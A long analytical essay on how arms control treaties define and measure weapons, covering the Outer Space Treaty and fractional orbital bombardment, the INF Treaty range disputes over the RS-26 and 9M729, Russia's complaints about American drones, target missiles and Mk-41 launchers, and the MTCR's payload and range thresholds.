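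The State Department went further than the warhead argument required. In a cable of guidance to every American diplomatic post on 10 November, it wrote that even a test with a live warhead would comply with the treaty, because the warhead "would not complete an orbit around the Earth". Keeny had advised playing down this full-orbit argument two days earlier, but the department now made it the official position. In the same cable, the department described FOBS as a land-based system that acted essentially as an ICBM. It also preserved American freedom to build one, although the government had examined and rejected the idea years earlier.

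McNamara's announcement surprised State Department and arms control officials, according to a newspaper report in CIA files. Some officials had argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits, and some members of Congress called the Soviet system a violation. A West German official in Bonn asked why the US government had chosen to announce that FOBS was lawful. He also thought the weapon was a bad sign for Soviet intentions on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then under negotiation.

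The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* suggests that this other treaty explains much of the American position, because the administration needed Soviet help to finish it. That is plausible. The later essay in the same magazine also suggests that the lenient reading protected American plans for nuclear-armed interceptors. This explanation is weaker because even Welsh's strict reading would have allowed those interceptors, which would have risen into space and detonated or fallen back without entering orbit.

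The administration had been less flexible about an American weapon. In June 1967, after a press report that the Pentagon wanted nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit, the State Department concluded internally that they would violate Article IV. The weapons would have stayed in orbit permanently, and no one could have told a defensive bomb from an offensive one. The Joint Chiefs had earlier tried to get a non-binding 1963 declaration to leave room for such a system. The treaty's drafters closed that loophole by naming nuclear weapons alongside weapons of mass destruction.

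Under the American interpretation, Article IV placed no practical limit on FOBS in peacetime. The Soviet Union could test the weapon without a warhead and keep it armed in silos. On Welsh's reading, a violation would begin with an armed launch, which would almost certainly mean that nuclear war had begun.

### SALT II's ban by name

In Article IX of SALT II, both sides agreed not to develop, test or deploy systems for placing weapons of mass destruction into Earth orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles" (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). Because the ban applied to the missile itself, even before launch, it closed the gap that the 1967 interpretation had left without trying to settle what "in orbit" meant.

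The word "including" implies that a fractional orbital missile is one kind of system for placing weapons into orbit. That was Welsh's view, and it fits awkwardly with what Washington had said in 1967. The negotiators may have wanted only to leave no doubt, and a definition in one treaty does not control the meaning of another. Still, a lawyer arguing for the strict reading of Article IV could cite the wording.

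The ban did not by itself require either side to dismantle existing launchers. The negotiators therefore wrote a separate understanding for the 18 launchers at the Tyuratam test range:

- The Soviet Union would dismantle or destroy twelve, starting when the treaty took effect and finishing within eight months, and would not replace them.
- It could convert the other six into launchers for testing missiles undergoing modernisation.
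- It would remove and destroy the fractional orbital missiles themselves.

These details mattered because the weapon was a modified ICBM, so its silos might have been usable for ordinary ICBMs. Launchers used only for testing or training did not count toward the ceiling of 2,400. Without the understanding, the Soviets could have kept 18 silos of uncertain status at a range where they were allowed to have test launchers.

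SALT II never entered into force, so the eight-month deadline never took effect. The Soviet Union later deactivated the system. START I again prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it expired in 2009, and China was not a party to either agreement.

### China's test of 2021

In August 2021, China tested an orbital system that released a hypersonic glide vehicle, a craft that flies through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can steer on the way down. US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall disclosed the test the next month and compared the system to FOBS. The Space Review reports that the vehicle could carry a nuclear warhead. In September 2022, the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, held a two-day classified meeting on Russian and Chinese development of such systems and possible American responses.

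The glide vehicle changes the military comparison more than the legal one. A steerable vehicle could correct some of the inaccuracy that McNamara counted against the Soviet weapon, and it would make the target harder to predict. Article IV still applies only if the rocket places a nuclear weapon in orbit. New Space Economy, a website on the space industry, distinguishes the modern combination of booster and glide vehicle from the Soviet weapon and notes that its booster may be orbital or only "near-orbital". If the booster stopped just short of orbital speed, even Welsh's definition would not cover the weapon.

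The Space Review's 2022 essay argues that fractional systems fall outside Article IV because, like ICBMs, they would carry nuclear weapons into space only in war. It extends this argument to weapons that would circle the Earth several times before striking, provided a state launched them as an act of war. That extension is hard to reconcile with the words "place in orbit". It also goes further than McNamara, who told reporters that repeated circuits would violate the agreement.

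Recent US conduct is closer to the lenient view. On 1 March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented Russia's Sarmat missile with an animated video that showed it attacking by way of the southern hemisphere. The State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with its new weapons but did not allege a breach of Article IV, as The Space Review noted at the time. Silence about an animated video is modest evidence of a legal position, but it is consistent with the department's 1967 position.

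Lawyers have not settled whether the treaty bans nuclear weapons in fractional orbit. Ground Based Space Matters' *The Outer Space Treaty’s Constraints on Certain Military Activities* (2023) treats it as clear that states may not place nuclear weapons in full orbit and may deploy nuclear-armed ICBMs. It says two major spacefaring nations appear to consider nuclear-armed fractional orbital systems lawful, but adds that "one may argue that that conclusion is not certain".

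## Missile range under the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, it set its limits in kilometres, and it included a rule for measuring the range of each kind of missile. The United States and Russia still could not agree on the range of one Russian missile, and the treaty ended in 2019.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Each side could inspect listed sites on the other's territory until May 2001. After that, both governments had to judge new missiles mainly by national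 technical means.

### Two ways to measure range

The treaty, in the text that the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) reproduces, banned the existing missiles by name. For any other missile, the measure of range depended on how it flew:

- A ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it.
- A cruise missile's range, as in SALT II, was the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion".

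A type rule like the one in SALT II applied to both kinds.

The treaty measured range differently for the two kinds of missile because a ballistic missile's range is easier to observe in flight. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and it then coasts along a predictable path, so a foreign radar can establish how far it went. A cruise missile can turn, circle or come down with fuel left in its tank. As the Congressional Research Service explains, analysts could rarely work out its maximum range from one flight, and would also need estimates of its weight and fuel load.

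The ballistic missile rule relied on the distance flown in tests, which both sides could observe but the testing state could choose. The cruise missile rule relied on how far the missile could fly, so testing it only over short distances did not make it legal. But calculating that distance required data that only the owner had in full, and the result varied with altitude, as it had under SALT II.

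Russia's Iskander launcher can fire both ballistic and cruise missiles, which the treaty treated differently. Russia had tested the Iskander's ballistic missile to just under 500 kilometres, which was enough to keep it outside the ban. It had tested one of the system's cruise missiles, the R-500, to only 360 kilometres, but some analysts thought the R-500 could fly several times farther. If they were right, it was illegal despite its short tests, because the treaty judged cruise missiles by how far they could fly.

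### The SS-20 and the upper boundary

The 5,500-kilometre line came from SALT II and reflected the distance between the two superpowers, not the Soviet Union's distance from Western Europe. The SS-20, which the Soviets began to deploy in the later 1970s, could carry three warheads about 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most NATO countries from Soviet territory, but not the United States or Canada.

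Soviet engineers had derived the SS-20 by shortening the SS-16, an ICBM that Moscow renounced in SALT II. ICBM launchers counted toward that treaty's ceiling, but SS-20 launchers faced no limit. The Soviets eventually destroyed 654 SS-20s, which together could have carried 1,962 warheads. They may have wanted such a missile anyway, but SALT II gave them an added reason to keep its range below that of an ICBM.

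The INF Treaty reversed this incentive. It banned a new ballistic missile with a tested range of 5,400 kilometres, while one that had flown 5,600 kilometres was an ICBM, which a state could keep within the limits of the strategic arms treaties. The negotiators also let each side build a longer-range missile with one stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable.

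In 1988, while the US Senate was considering ratification, some senators asked whether the Soviets could build a missile like the SS-20, fly it once beyond 5,500 kilometres and then test it at shorter distances. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiating team, confirmed that a single flight beyond that distance would take a missile out of the treaty. The treaty named the SS-20, which prevented the Soviets from doing this with that missile but not with a successor.

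The State Department then qualified Glitman's answer in a letter. It wrote that the missile could still count as a new type under the INF Treaty if the long flight used a different configuration of stages and warheads from the later flights. It did not say whether the Soviets agreed.

### The RS-26 and one long flight

Two decades later, Russia developed a missile that closely matched the case the senators had asked about, the solid-fuelled RS-26, also called Rubezh. Work on it began in 2008. *RS-26 Rubezh*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists five tests. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025) adds a sixth, in December 2013.

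| Date | Route | Distance | Reported payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2011 | Plesetsk to Kura | Failed after 8 km | One warhead |
| 23 May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | 5,700–5,800 km | One light warhead, or a dummy |
| 24 October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,000 km | Heavier, probably one warhead |
| 6 June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,000 km | New design, perhaps several warheads |
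| 18 December 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,000 km | Several warheads |
| March 2015 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,000 km | Not specified |

The May 2012 flight exceeded the treaty's upper range limit by only 200 to 300 kilometres, but under the treaty's wording that was enough to put the missile outside the treaty, and shorter flights could not change that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* cited the long flight in response to critics who had judged the missile by its June 2013 test.

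The short flights may have had innocent explanations. Russia tests its missile defence radars at Sary-Shagan, so a missile designed to get past such defences might well be tested there. Russia had also sent older SS-25s, which are undoubtedly ICBMs, along the same route. Russian sources said that flights inside the test ranges kept the new payload away from the foreign ships that watch Kamchatka, where the Kura range lies.

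Critics were more interested in what the RS-26 was for. Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, distinguished violation, which breaks a specific rule, from circumvention, which uses loopholes to obtain a prohibited capability. In a 2014 essay republished in *The INF Treaty and New START* (2026), he described the missile as an apparent replacement for the SS-20. Russian press reports said the first missiles would go to Irkutsk, and a range of 6,000 kilometres from there would more than cover China.

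Rehbein and Swegle asked the narrower question of whether the missile could fly 5,500 kilometres with several warheads aboard. A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so the flight with one light warhead did not show that it could. This did not matter under Glitman's reading, but it could have decided the case under the State Department's letter, because the version with several warheads is not known to have flown farther than about 2,000 kilometres.

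Russia had the better argument on the treaty's text. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Rubezh Ballistic Missile Disappears Off the Radar* reports that Russian experts also pointed out that, by presenting the RS-26 as an ICBM, Moscow would have to count it toward its strategic limits, which had not covered the SS-20. But the suspicion about the RS-26's purpose was reasonable, since Russia already had ICBMs with far longer ranges and chose to fly this one mostly at 2,000 kilometres.

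The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. Russia planned to exhibit the missile to American inspectors under New START in November 2015, then postponed the exhibition and never held it. In March 2018 an unnamed Russian industry source said the government had dropped the RS-26 from its armament plan to pay for another weapon.

### Two series of tests for the 9M729

The case that ended the treaty concerned a cruise missile. In July 2014 the State Department accused Russia of testing one with a prohibited range, but did not identify it. Schneider had written in February of that year that the missile was "almost certainly" the R-500. American officials later ruled that out, and in November 2017 they published the Russian designation, 9M729. Moscow did not acknowledge that the missile existed until then.

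The fullest American account came a year later, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said Russia began developing the missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and finished testing it by 2015. By his account, Russia first flew it "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

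The sequence mattered because the treaty allowed some long flights from land. A navy developing a missile for ships may want to test it ashore first, where a launch is cheaper and easier to monitor. The negotiators therefore exempted a cruise missile that was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" if its owner launched it at a test site, from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and could be told apart from operational launchers.

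Each series of flights could have been legal on its own. The long flights could have belonged to a missile for ships or aircraft, and the short ones to a ground-launched missile with too little fuel to reach 500 kilometres. But if the same missile made both, neither explanation worked, because the long flights proved its range and the mobile launcher proved that it was a ground-based weapon. Keeping the flights from that launcher short did not make the missile legal under the cruise missile rule.

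The treaty's exemption covered only missiles not intended for use on land, so if Russia had planned a ground-based weapon from the start, as Coats claimed, even its first long flight was a violation. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) concluded that the breach would come later, when Russia put the missile on a road-mobile launcher. Observers of the first long flight could not have known Russia's plan. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about the tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

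Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect the ratification of New START. The need to connect two sets of tests explains part of the delay at least as well. It is a weaker explanation for why the administration briefed Congress in late 2011 but did not raise the matter with Russia until 2013.

Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as Washington claimed. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander system. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres, about 4 percent below the limit. That flight could not prove the missile's maximum range, because Russia could have loaded less fuel or ended the flight early. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer questions about the earlier flights from the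 fixed launcher.

### The display of January 2019

On 15 January 2019, American and Russian officials met in Geneva. Press reports said the Russians offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly a prohibited distance. In return, they wanted a demonstration concerning American launchers in Romania, which they said could fire banned missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment.

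Eight days later Russia went ahead and showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. Russian officials said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the similar 9M728, but that a larger warhead and guidance system took up the extra length and the range was no greater. No American or NATO officials attended.

The United States objected that a canister on a stand could not show how far the missile inside would fly. The objection was sound, because a closed tube hides the fuel tank and the engine. Visitors had to trust what Russia told them about the interior even to accept the official explanation of the extra length.

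Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary for arms control, went further and argued that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". She was right that an inspection could not settle the matter, since Russia might have prepared a special missile for it. But access to the tank and engine would have helped, since analysts had come close to the Backfire's true range with much less information. The United States instead demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, which left Russia no way to prove its case, although by then the United States had no doubt that the case was false.

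Neither government published enough for outsiders to check its claims. The United States told Russia the coordinates of the tests and gave it information on their history, but did not release the dates, the distances or the data from individual flights. Its public estimate of the missile's range was "between 500 and 5,500 kilometers", the same limits as the ban. It also did not publish its evidence that one missile had flown in both series, though its case depended on that claim. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* noted that few technical details were available. Russia did not disclose the missile's fuel load.

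American officials had a reason for secrecy. Coats accused Russia of demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The two governments had previously had much the same argument over encrypted data from the SS-25.

### The end of the treaty and the missiles used in Ukraine

Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian violation and the growth of intermediate-range forces in China, which had never been a party. Both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

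Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Western governments replied that Russia had already deployed the 9M729, and Coats had said that it had fielded "multiple battalions" by late 2018. Moscow said on 4 August 2025 that it would no longer limit where it deployed nuclear-capable missiles of this range, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025).

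Russia had already used one such missile in combat on 21 November 2024, when it struck a missile factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a ballistic missile that released six warheads, each of which split into six smaller projectiles. Vladimir Putin called it the Oreshnik and described it as new. A Pentagon spokesperson said it was based on the RS-26, while Ukrainian military intelligence linked it to a different programme called Kedr. Rehbein and Swegle do not decide between the two accounts and think the missile may combine features of both. If the Pentagon is right, a missile that Russia had presented as an ICBM because of one flight became the basis for an intermediate-range weapon, as critics of the RS-26 had feared. By late February 2026 Russia had used the Oreshnik against Ukraine twice.

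Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had also fired the 9M729 in combat, twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025. A law enforcement source later reported at least four more launches on 17 February 2026, according to Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026). Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes concluded from photographs that debris very probably came from the 9M729. Some fragments were stamped with the missile's designation. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken.

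The best evidence on range comes from a missile that hit a house in Lapaiivka, near Lviv, on 5 October 2025 and killed five people. Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office told Reuters that the missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the maximum that Ryabkov had given. That figure comes from one side in the war, but the village is over 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a 9M729 fired from anywhere in Russia would have exceeded the old limit.

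Estimates of its full range go higher. CSIS's Missile Threat website gives 2,500 kilometres. *Огромная "дура" долетит до Ужгорода и Львова* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Телеграф, reports a figure of 1,500 kilometres from a Telegram monitoring channel, which is much weaker evidence.

The same article says that Russia sent the missile back for further work after failed launches in 2022. The version that hit Lapaiivka may therefore differ from the one whose canister Russia displayed in 2019, and Moscow could argue that it extended the range after the treaty ended. That would mean engineers raised the range from under 480 kilometres to over 1,200 within about six years while keeping the designation. It seems more likely that the missile could already fly much farther than 500 kilometres when Russia displayed the canister.

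## Drones, target missiles and launchers under the INF Treaty

Russia denied that its 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty and accused the United States of breaking it by flying armed drones, launching target missiles to test its missile defences, and installing a naval launcher, the Mk-41, on land in Europe. The State Department dismissed the charges as an attempt to deflect attention from the 9M729. But Russia had complained about target missiles in 1999 and about drones in the early 2000s, long before the dispute over that missile, and the department's account roughly confirms those dates. Whatever Russia's motives, each charge depended on what the treaty's definitions meant.

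### Armed drones

The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban covered ground-launched cruise missiles that were also "weapon-delivery vehicles". If a state had tested or deployed one missile to deliver a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle.

The Russian Embassy in Singapore's *Press release on the INF Treaty* (2019) argued that some American drones fully met the treaty's definition, because the definition did not mention launchers or whether a vehicle was reusable. On this literal reading, any armed drone that took off from land and had a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres was illegal.

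The United States replied that "missile" meant a one-way system. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces most of a State Department fact sheet that names five armed American drones, including the Predator and the Reaper, and describes them all as reusable. The Congressional Research Service added that drones take off and land like aircraft and carry weapons instead of being weapons. It also suggested they might not count as "unmanned", since pilots on the ground control them.

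The argument that a remote pilot makes a drone manned is weak. "Unmanned" normally means that nobody is aboard, and if an operator on the ground made a vehicle manned, a state could have escaped the ban by adding a radio link to a cruise missile. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, argued instead in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that Moscow had offered no evidence that any American drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle. That defence is hard to maintain because the State Department itself lists the armed models in use.

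The drone's return to base matters more, because the treaty's fuel-exhaustion rule measured a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", which implies a one-way flight. Under that rule, a drone that could strike a target 250 kilometres away and fly home would have a range of at least 500 kilometres and fall under the ban, even though it could not attack a target 500 kilometres away and return.

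Russia could answer that the negotiators had defined a cruise missile as a "vehicle", and that a definition normally overrides a word's everyday meaning. The negotiators also could have copied SALT II's exemption to leave drones out of the INF definition, but they did not. The omission could mean that they wanted to cover drones, or that nobody in 1987 was thinking about armed drones that return from their missions.

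Russia's reading, that armed drones were cruise missiles, would also have restricted its own programmes more than it admitted. When the State Department pointed out that Russian firms were developing armed drones, Russia replied that it had deployed none with a prohibited range and that research was not a violation. But the treaty banned production and flight tests as well as possession, so under its own reading Russia could have designed a long-range armed drone but not flown it.

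Russia's reading was closer to the wording of the definition, but the American reading fit the treaty as a whole better. The American reading still banned some drones, because a drone that destroys itself on its target makes a one-way flight.

### Target missiles

Engineers test missile defences against rockets that fly like enemy missiles. The United States built several kinds from old motors, including those of retired Minuteman II ICBMs. One of these targets, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres, well inside the banned range.

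The negotiators had foreseen such rockets. Article VII(12) allowed "booster systems" that might otherwise count as banned missiles, on these conditions:

- their stages were of existing types and differed from the stages of the missiles that the treaty banned by name;
- the owner used them only for research and development, to test objects other than the boosters themselves;
- each side had no more than 35 launchers for them;
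- the launchers were fixed, above ground and at declared research sites.

Each side also had to give ten days' notice of a launch. The other side had no right to inspect the research sites.

The United States said it had met every condition and had sent Russia notifications and documents. Russia objected that the targets matched banned missiles in range, speed, control systems and the size and weight of their warheads. It added that in some launches there was no interceptor, and the target flew its whole course and released a payload, which often included manoeuvrable warheads and decoys. Russia called such a flight "completely identical" to a weapon test. Russian officials also claimed that some targets might contain guidance parts from Pershing missiles, which the treaty had banned.

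A rocket's resemblance to a banned missile could not by itself prove a violation, because the exception existed for such rockets. The treaty also let each side remove guidance sets from missiles before destroying the missiles, and then reuse the sets.

Whether the exception covered a flight without an interceptor depended on what else was being tested. If a radar was tracking the target, the launch tested an object other than the booster, as the exception required. If nothing else was being tested, the launch was a test of the rocket itself and fell outside the exception. Foreign observers could count launchers and perhaps identify stages, but they could not see what the engineers wanted to learn, and one flight could easily test both the rocket and other equipment.

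American officials also argued that the targets had never carried warheads and so had never been tested for weapon delivery. This was less convincing, since states also leave live warheads off new missiles during development. The requirement to use existing types of stage gave more protection against abuse, because it prevented a state from using target launches to develop a new rocket motor, though the state might still have learned something about guidance or reentry. Russia's 2019 statement did not identify any launch in which only the booster was under test, so on the public evidence the United States had the stronger case.

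### The Mk-41 launcher on land

Aegis Ashore is an American missile defence system that puts the radar and interceptors of a navy destroyer on land. A site in Romania became operational in May 2016, and the United States planned another in Poland. Both sites were to use the Mk-41, a vertical launcher that can fire interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles when installed on ships.

A Tomahawk launched from a ship was legal under the INF Treaty. Russia argued that moving the launcher ashore turned it into a banned launcher of ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs), because it could then fire Tomahawks from land. Russia pointed out that the ground-launched Tomahawks the United States had once deployed, and later destroyed under the treaty, looked almost the same as the naval version.

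The treaty defined a GLCM launcher as a fixed launcher or a mobile land-based mechanism "for launching a GLCM". The Congressional Research Service calls the definitions "somewhat circular" because a missile is ground-launched if it leaves a ground-based launcher, and a launcher is banned if it launches such a missile. The treaty partly addressed this by classifying launchers by type. If a launcher had "contained or launched" a particular type of GLCM, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of that missile. These provisions allow three ways to classify a launcher.

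| Test for a launcher | Basis in the treaty | Result for the site in Romania |
|---|---|---|
| What launchers of its type have held or fired | The type rules | Allowed |
| What it is equipped to fire | The words "for launching a GLCM" | Allowed, if the American description was accurate |
| What it could fire after changes | No explicit provision | Banned, if the changes were feasible |

The strongest US argument was that Aegis Ashore had, in the State Department's words, "never contained, launched, or been tested for launching" a prohibited missile. Ships had fired Tomahawks from Mk-41 launchers, but those were sea-launched missiles, so they did not count even if the launchers on land and at sea were the same type. The treaty also exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, which covered the site's interceptors. But that exemption did not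 mention launchers, so it could not protect a launcher that could also fire other missiles.

The State Department also argued that the site's equipment could not fire a Tomahawk. According to its fact sheet, the land-based launcher shared some structural components with the naval one but was "not the same launcher". It lacked the software, fire control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed for offensive missiles. Russia replied that American officers and the system's developers had called the two launchers "almost identical".

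The US Missile Defense Agency's own descriptions gave Russia's case some support. A version of its fact sheet *Aegis Ashore* archived in 2013 said the system would use "the same components" as new destroyers, including the launching system and computer processors. A version archived in 2016 changed this to "similar combat system elements". The agency may have altered the design or just chosen its words more carefully. The lists are too general to show whether the launcher had the software and hardware to fire Tomahawks.

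The differences that Washington cited did not rule out later conversion. Moore, who defended the American position, acknowledged that a naval Mk-41 could hold various missiles, depending on the canister, and that crews could modify it at sea with certain software changes. A land-based launcher might have needed new hardware as well. Neither government published an estimate of how long the conversion would take or whether a satellite could detect it. Russia's worry was practical as well as legal, because the United States had announced plans for a new nuclear cruise missile for ships, and Moscow feared that such missiles might end up in the Romanian or Polish cells.

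The treaty did not ban launchers for being easy to convert, so Russia's charge had little support in the text. The United States offered the reassurance that the launchers lacked the necessary software, but nobody could see that from outside the site. The INF Treaty did not require functionally related observable differences for launchers, as SALT II had for some aircraft. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Washington might still take extra steps for political reasons. American agreements with Romania and Poland recorded the sites' defensive purpose, but those were promises to the host countries.

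Jeffrey Lewis, the missile specialist, said the United States had offered to let the Russians "take a look and reassure themselves", and that the Russians had refused. His remarks appear second-hand in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, which describes the offer as an inspection to verify that the sites contained no Tomahawks. The inspection would have shown what the cells held that day, but to show what they could launch, the United States would have had to open up the control system or demonstrate its limits. Russia offered a demonstration of this kind in January 2019, and the United States rejected it.

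### The Special Verification Commission

The INF Treaty had its own forum for such complaints, the Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene. It was supposed to resolve compliance questions and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. Like the Standing Consultative Commission under SALT, it depended on agreement between the governments.

The State Department says it answered the complaints about target missiles and drones "in great detail" in the Commission, around 1999 for the targets and more than 15 years before December 2017 for the drones. The Commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016, so it must have discussed the drones by 2000, slightly earlier than Russia's "early 2000s" suggests. The gap mattered most for the Mk-41, because the United States planned, built and opened the Romanian site while there were no Commission sessions at which Russia could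 raise the issue.

The United States called a session in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016, mainly over the Russian cruise missile. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which like Russia had inherited obligations from the Soviet Union, also attended. The participants disclosed publicly only that they had discussed compliance. The Congressional Research Service thinks the United States and Russia probably set out all their complaints and resolved none. At a second session, from 12 to 14 December 2017, the participants agreed that the treaty was still important. VOA counts the two sessions among six meetings of technical experts that the United States convened on the Russian missile from 2014.

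The Commission was a suitable place to amend the definitions, for example by excluding reusable drones in an agreed statement or requiring land-based Mk-41s to have a visible feature that prevented them from holding a Tomahawk. There is no public sign that the parties drafted any such change. By early 2019 each government wanted the other to destroy the weapons in dispute. On 7 February, Russia's defence ministry proposed that the United States return to compliance by destroying its Mk-41 launchers, target missiles and combat drones, according to Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry invites U.S. defense attache* (2019).

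### The test of August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a conventional cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California. The Pentagon's announcement, published with the video *DOD Conducts Ground-launched Cruise Missile Test* (Howe, 2019), said the missile left a "ground mobile launcher" and hit its target after more than 500 kilometres. A Pentagon spokesperson told Jane's that the Navy and the department's Strategic Capabilities Office had fired a Tomahawk variant from a Mk-41 launcher. Versions of the Tomahawk have ranges of 1,250 to 2,500 kilometres, according to *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019).

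The launch showed that the basic design of the Mk-41 allowed it to fire a Tomahawk from land. This supported Russia's fear that the European launchers could be adapted to do the same. The Pentagon had probably started preparing before the treaty ended, since sixteen days is very little time to arrange such a test. It had announced research into ground-launched missiles in December 2017 and said the work would comply with the treaty.

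The test did not show that the launchers in Romania could have fired the same missile. The Pentagon said that the system it had tested was different from the ones in Europe and that those could not fire a Tomahawk, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Tests First Ground-Launched Cruise Missile Since INF Withdrawal*. Engineers may have fitted the test launcher with everything the State Department said Aegis Ashore lacked. The test also did not show how much work it would have taken to convert the launchers in Romania.

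The San Nicolas launch could not make the Romanian site illegal in retrospect either, because the treaty no longer applied. Had the treaty still been in force, the launch would have violated it, and every launcher of that type would have been banned. The Romanian site's status would then have depended on whether its launchers were of the same type as the one on San Nicolas. Washington would have cited the different software and equipment, and Moscow the shared name and structure. SALT II had a 5 percent test for missiles, but the INF Treaty's definitions included no comparable measure for deciding whether two launchers were of the same type.

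Russia kept using the treaty's launcher rules after the treaty ended. When it gave up its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in August 2025, it complained about a new American ballistic missile, the Precision Strike Missile. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that the missile had a design maximum of 499 kilometres and that the United States tested it beyond that distance in October 2021. The missile is fired from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that also fires much shorter-range rockets. Under the treaty's type rule, one launch of a missile with a tested range of 500 kilometres would have made every HIMARS a banned launcher, including those that had only ever carried the shorter-range rockets.

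## Payload and range in missile export controls

The Precision Strike Missile's design range was just under the old INF limit. Companies that sell missiles abroad have a similar reason to quote ranges just under 300 kilometres, a threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The regime covers exports of missiles and missile technology, not the weapons a state builds for itself. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Classifying a missile therefore requires measuring both payload and range, which depend on each other.

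The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among exporting countries, not a treaty. In its own description, it is "an informal political understanding" that creates no legal obligations. France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States began discussing it in 1983 and announced it with Canada and Japan in April 1987. It now has 35 members, known as partners. They apply a common export policy, the Guidelines, to a common list of goods, the Annex. They change these documents by consensus, but each government decides on its own exports. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out that no partner can veto another's sale. No regime-wide body checks compliance.

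### Categories I and II

Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages and engines. Governments are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these exports, whatever the buyer wants them for, and to license them only rarely. The Guidelines ban outright the export of factories for making them.

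Category II contains less sensitive goods, including complete missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres but only with a smaller payload. Governments have more freedom to license these, but the strong presumption of denial still applies if they judge that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

The 500-kilogram payload limit is usually explained as about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead that a new nuclear state might build, and the 300-kilometre range limit as about the shortest distance over which such a state would need to fire it in a compact region. Ford (2020), writing as a US assistant secretary of state in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, treated the two limits together as the regime's definition of a nuclear-capable missile.

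Neither the payload threshold nor the range threshold marks a physical boundary. A skilled designer can make a nuclear warhead lighter than 500 kilograms. In 1992 the partners extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, whose payloads can be lighter still, but kept the 500-kilogram threshold. The rule about a buyer's intentions partly covers these lighter payloads, though it depends on what the exporting government knows about the buyer.

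### How the Annex defines payload and range

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines payload as the total mass that a system can carry or deliver and that it does not use to maintain flight. What this includes varies with the vehicle:

- On a ballistic missile with a separating warhead section, payload includes that section, its own guidance, any decoys, and most of the bus that releases it.
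- On a cruise missile, it includes the explosive, the fuze and any removable supports.
- On a space launcher, it includes the satellite, the adapter that holds it and any small motor that moves it to its final orbit.
- On other drones, it includes cameras, sensors and even a removable recovery parachute.

A drone with 500 kilograms of cameras is therefore in the same position as a cruise missile with 500 kilograms of explosive.

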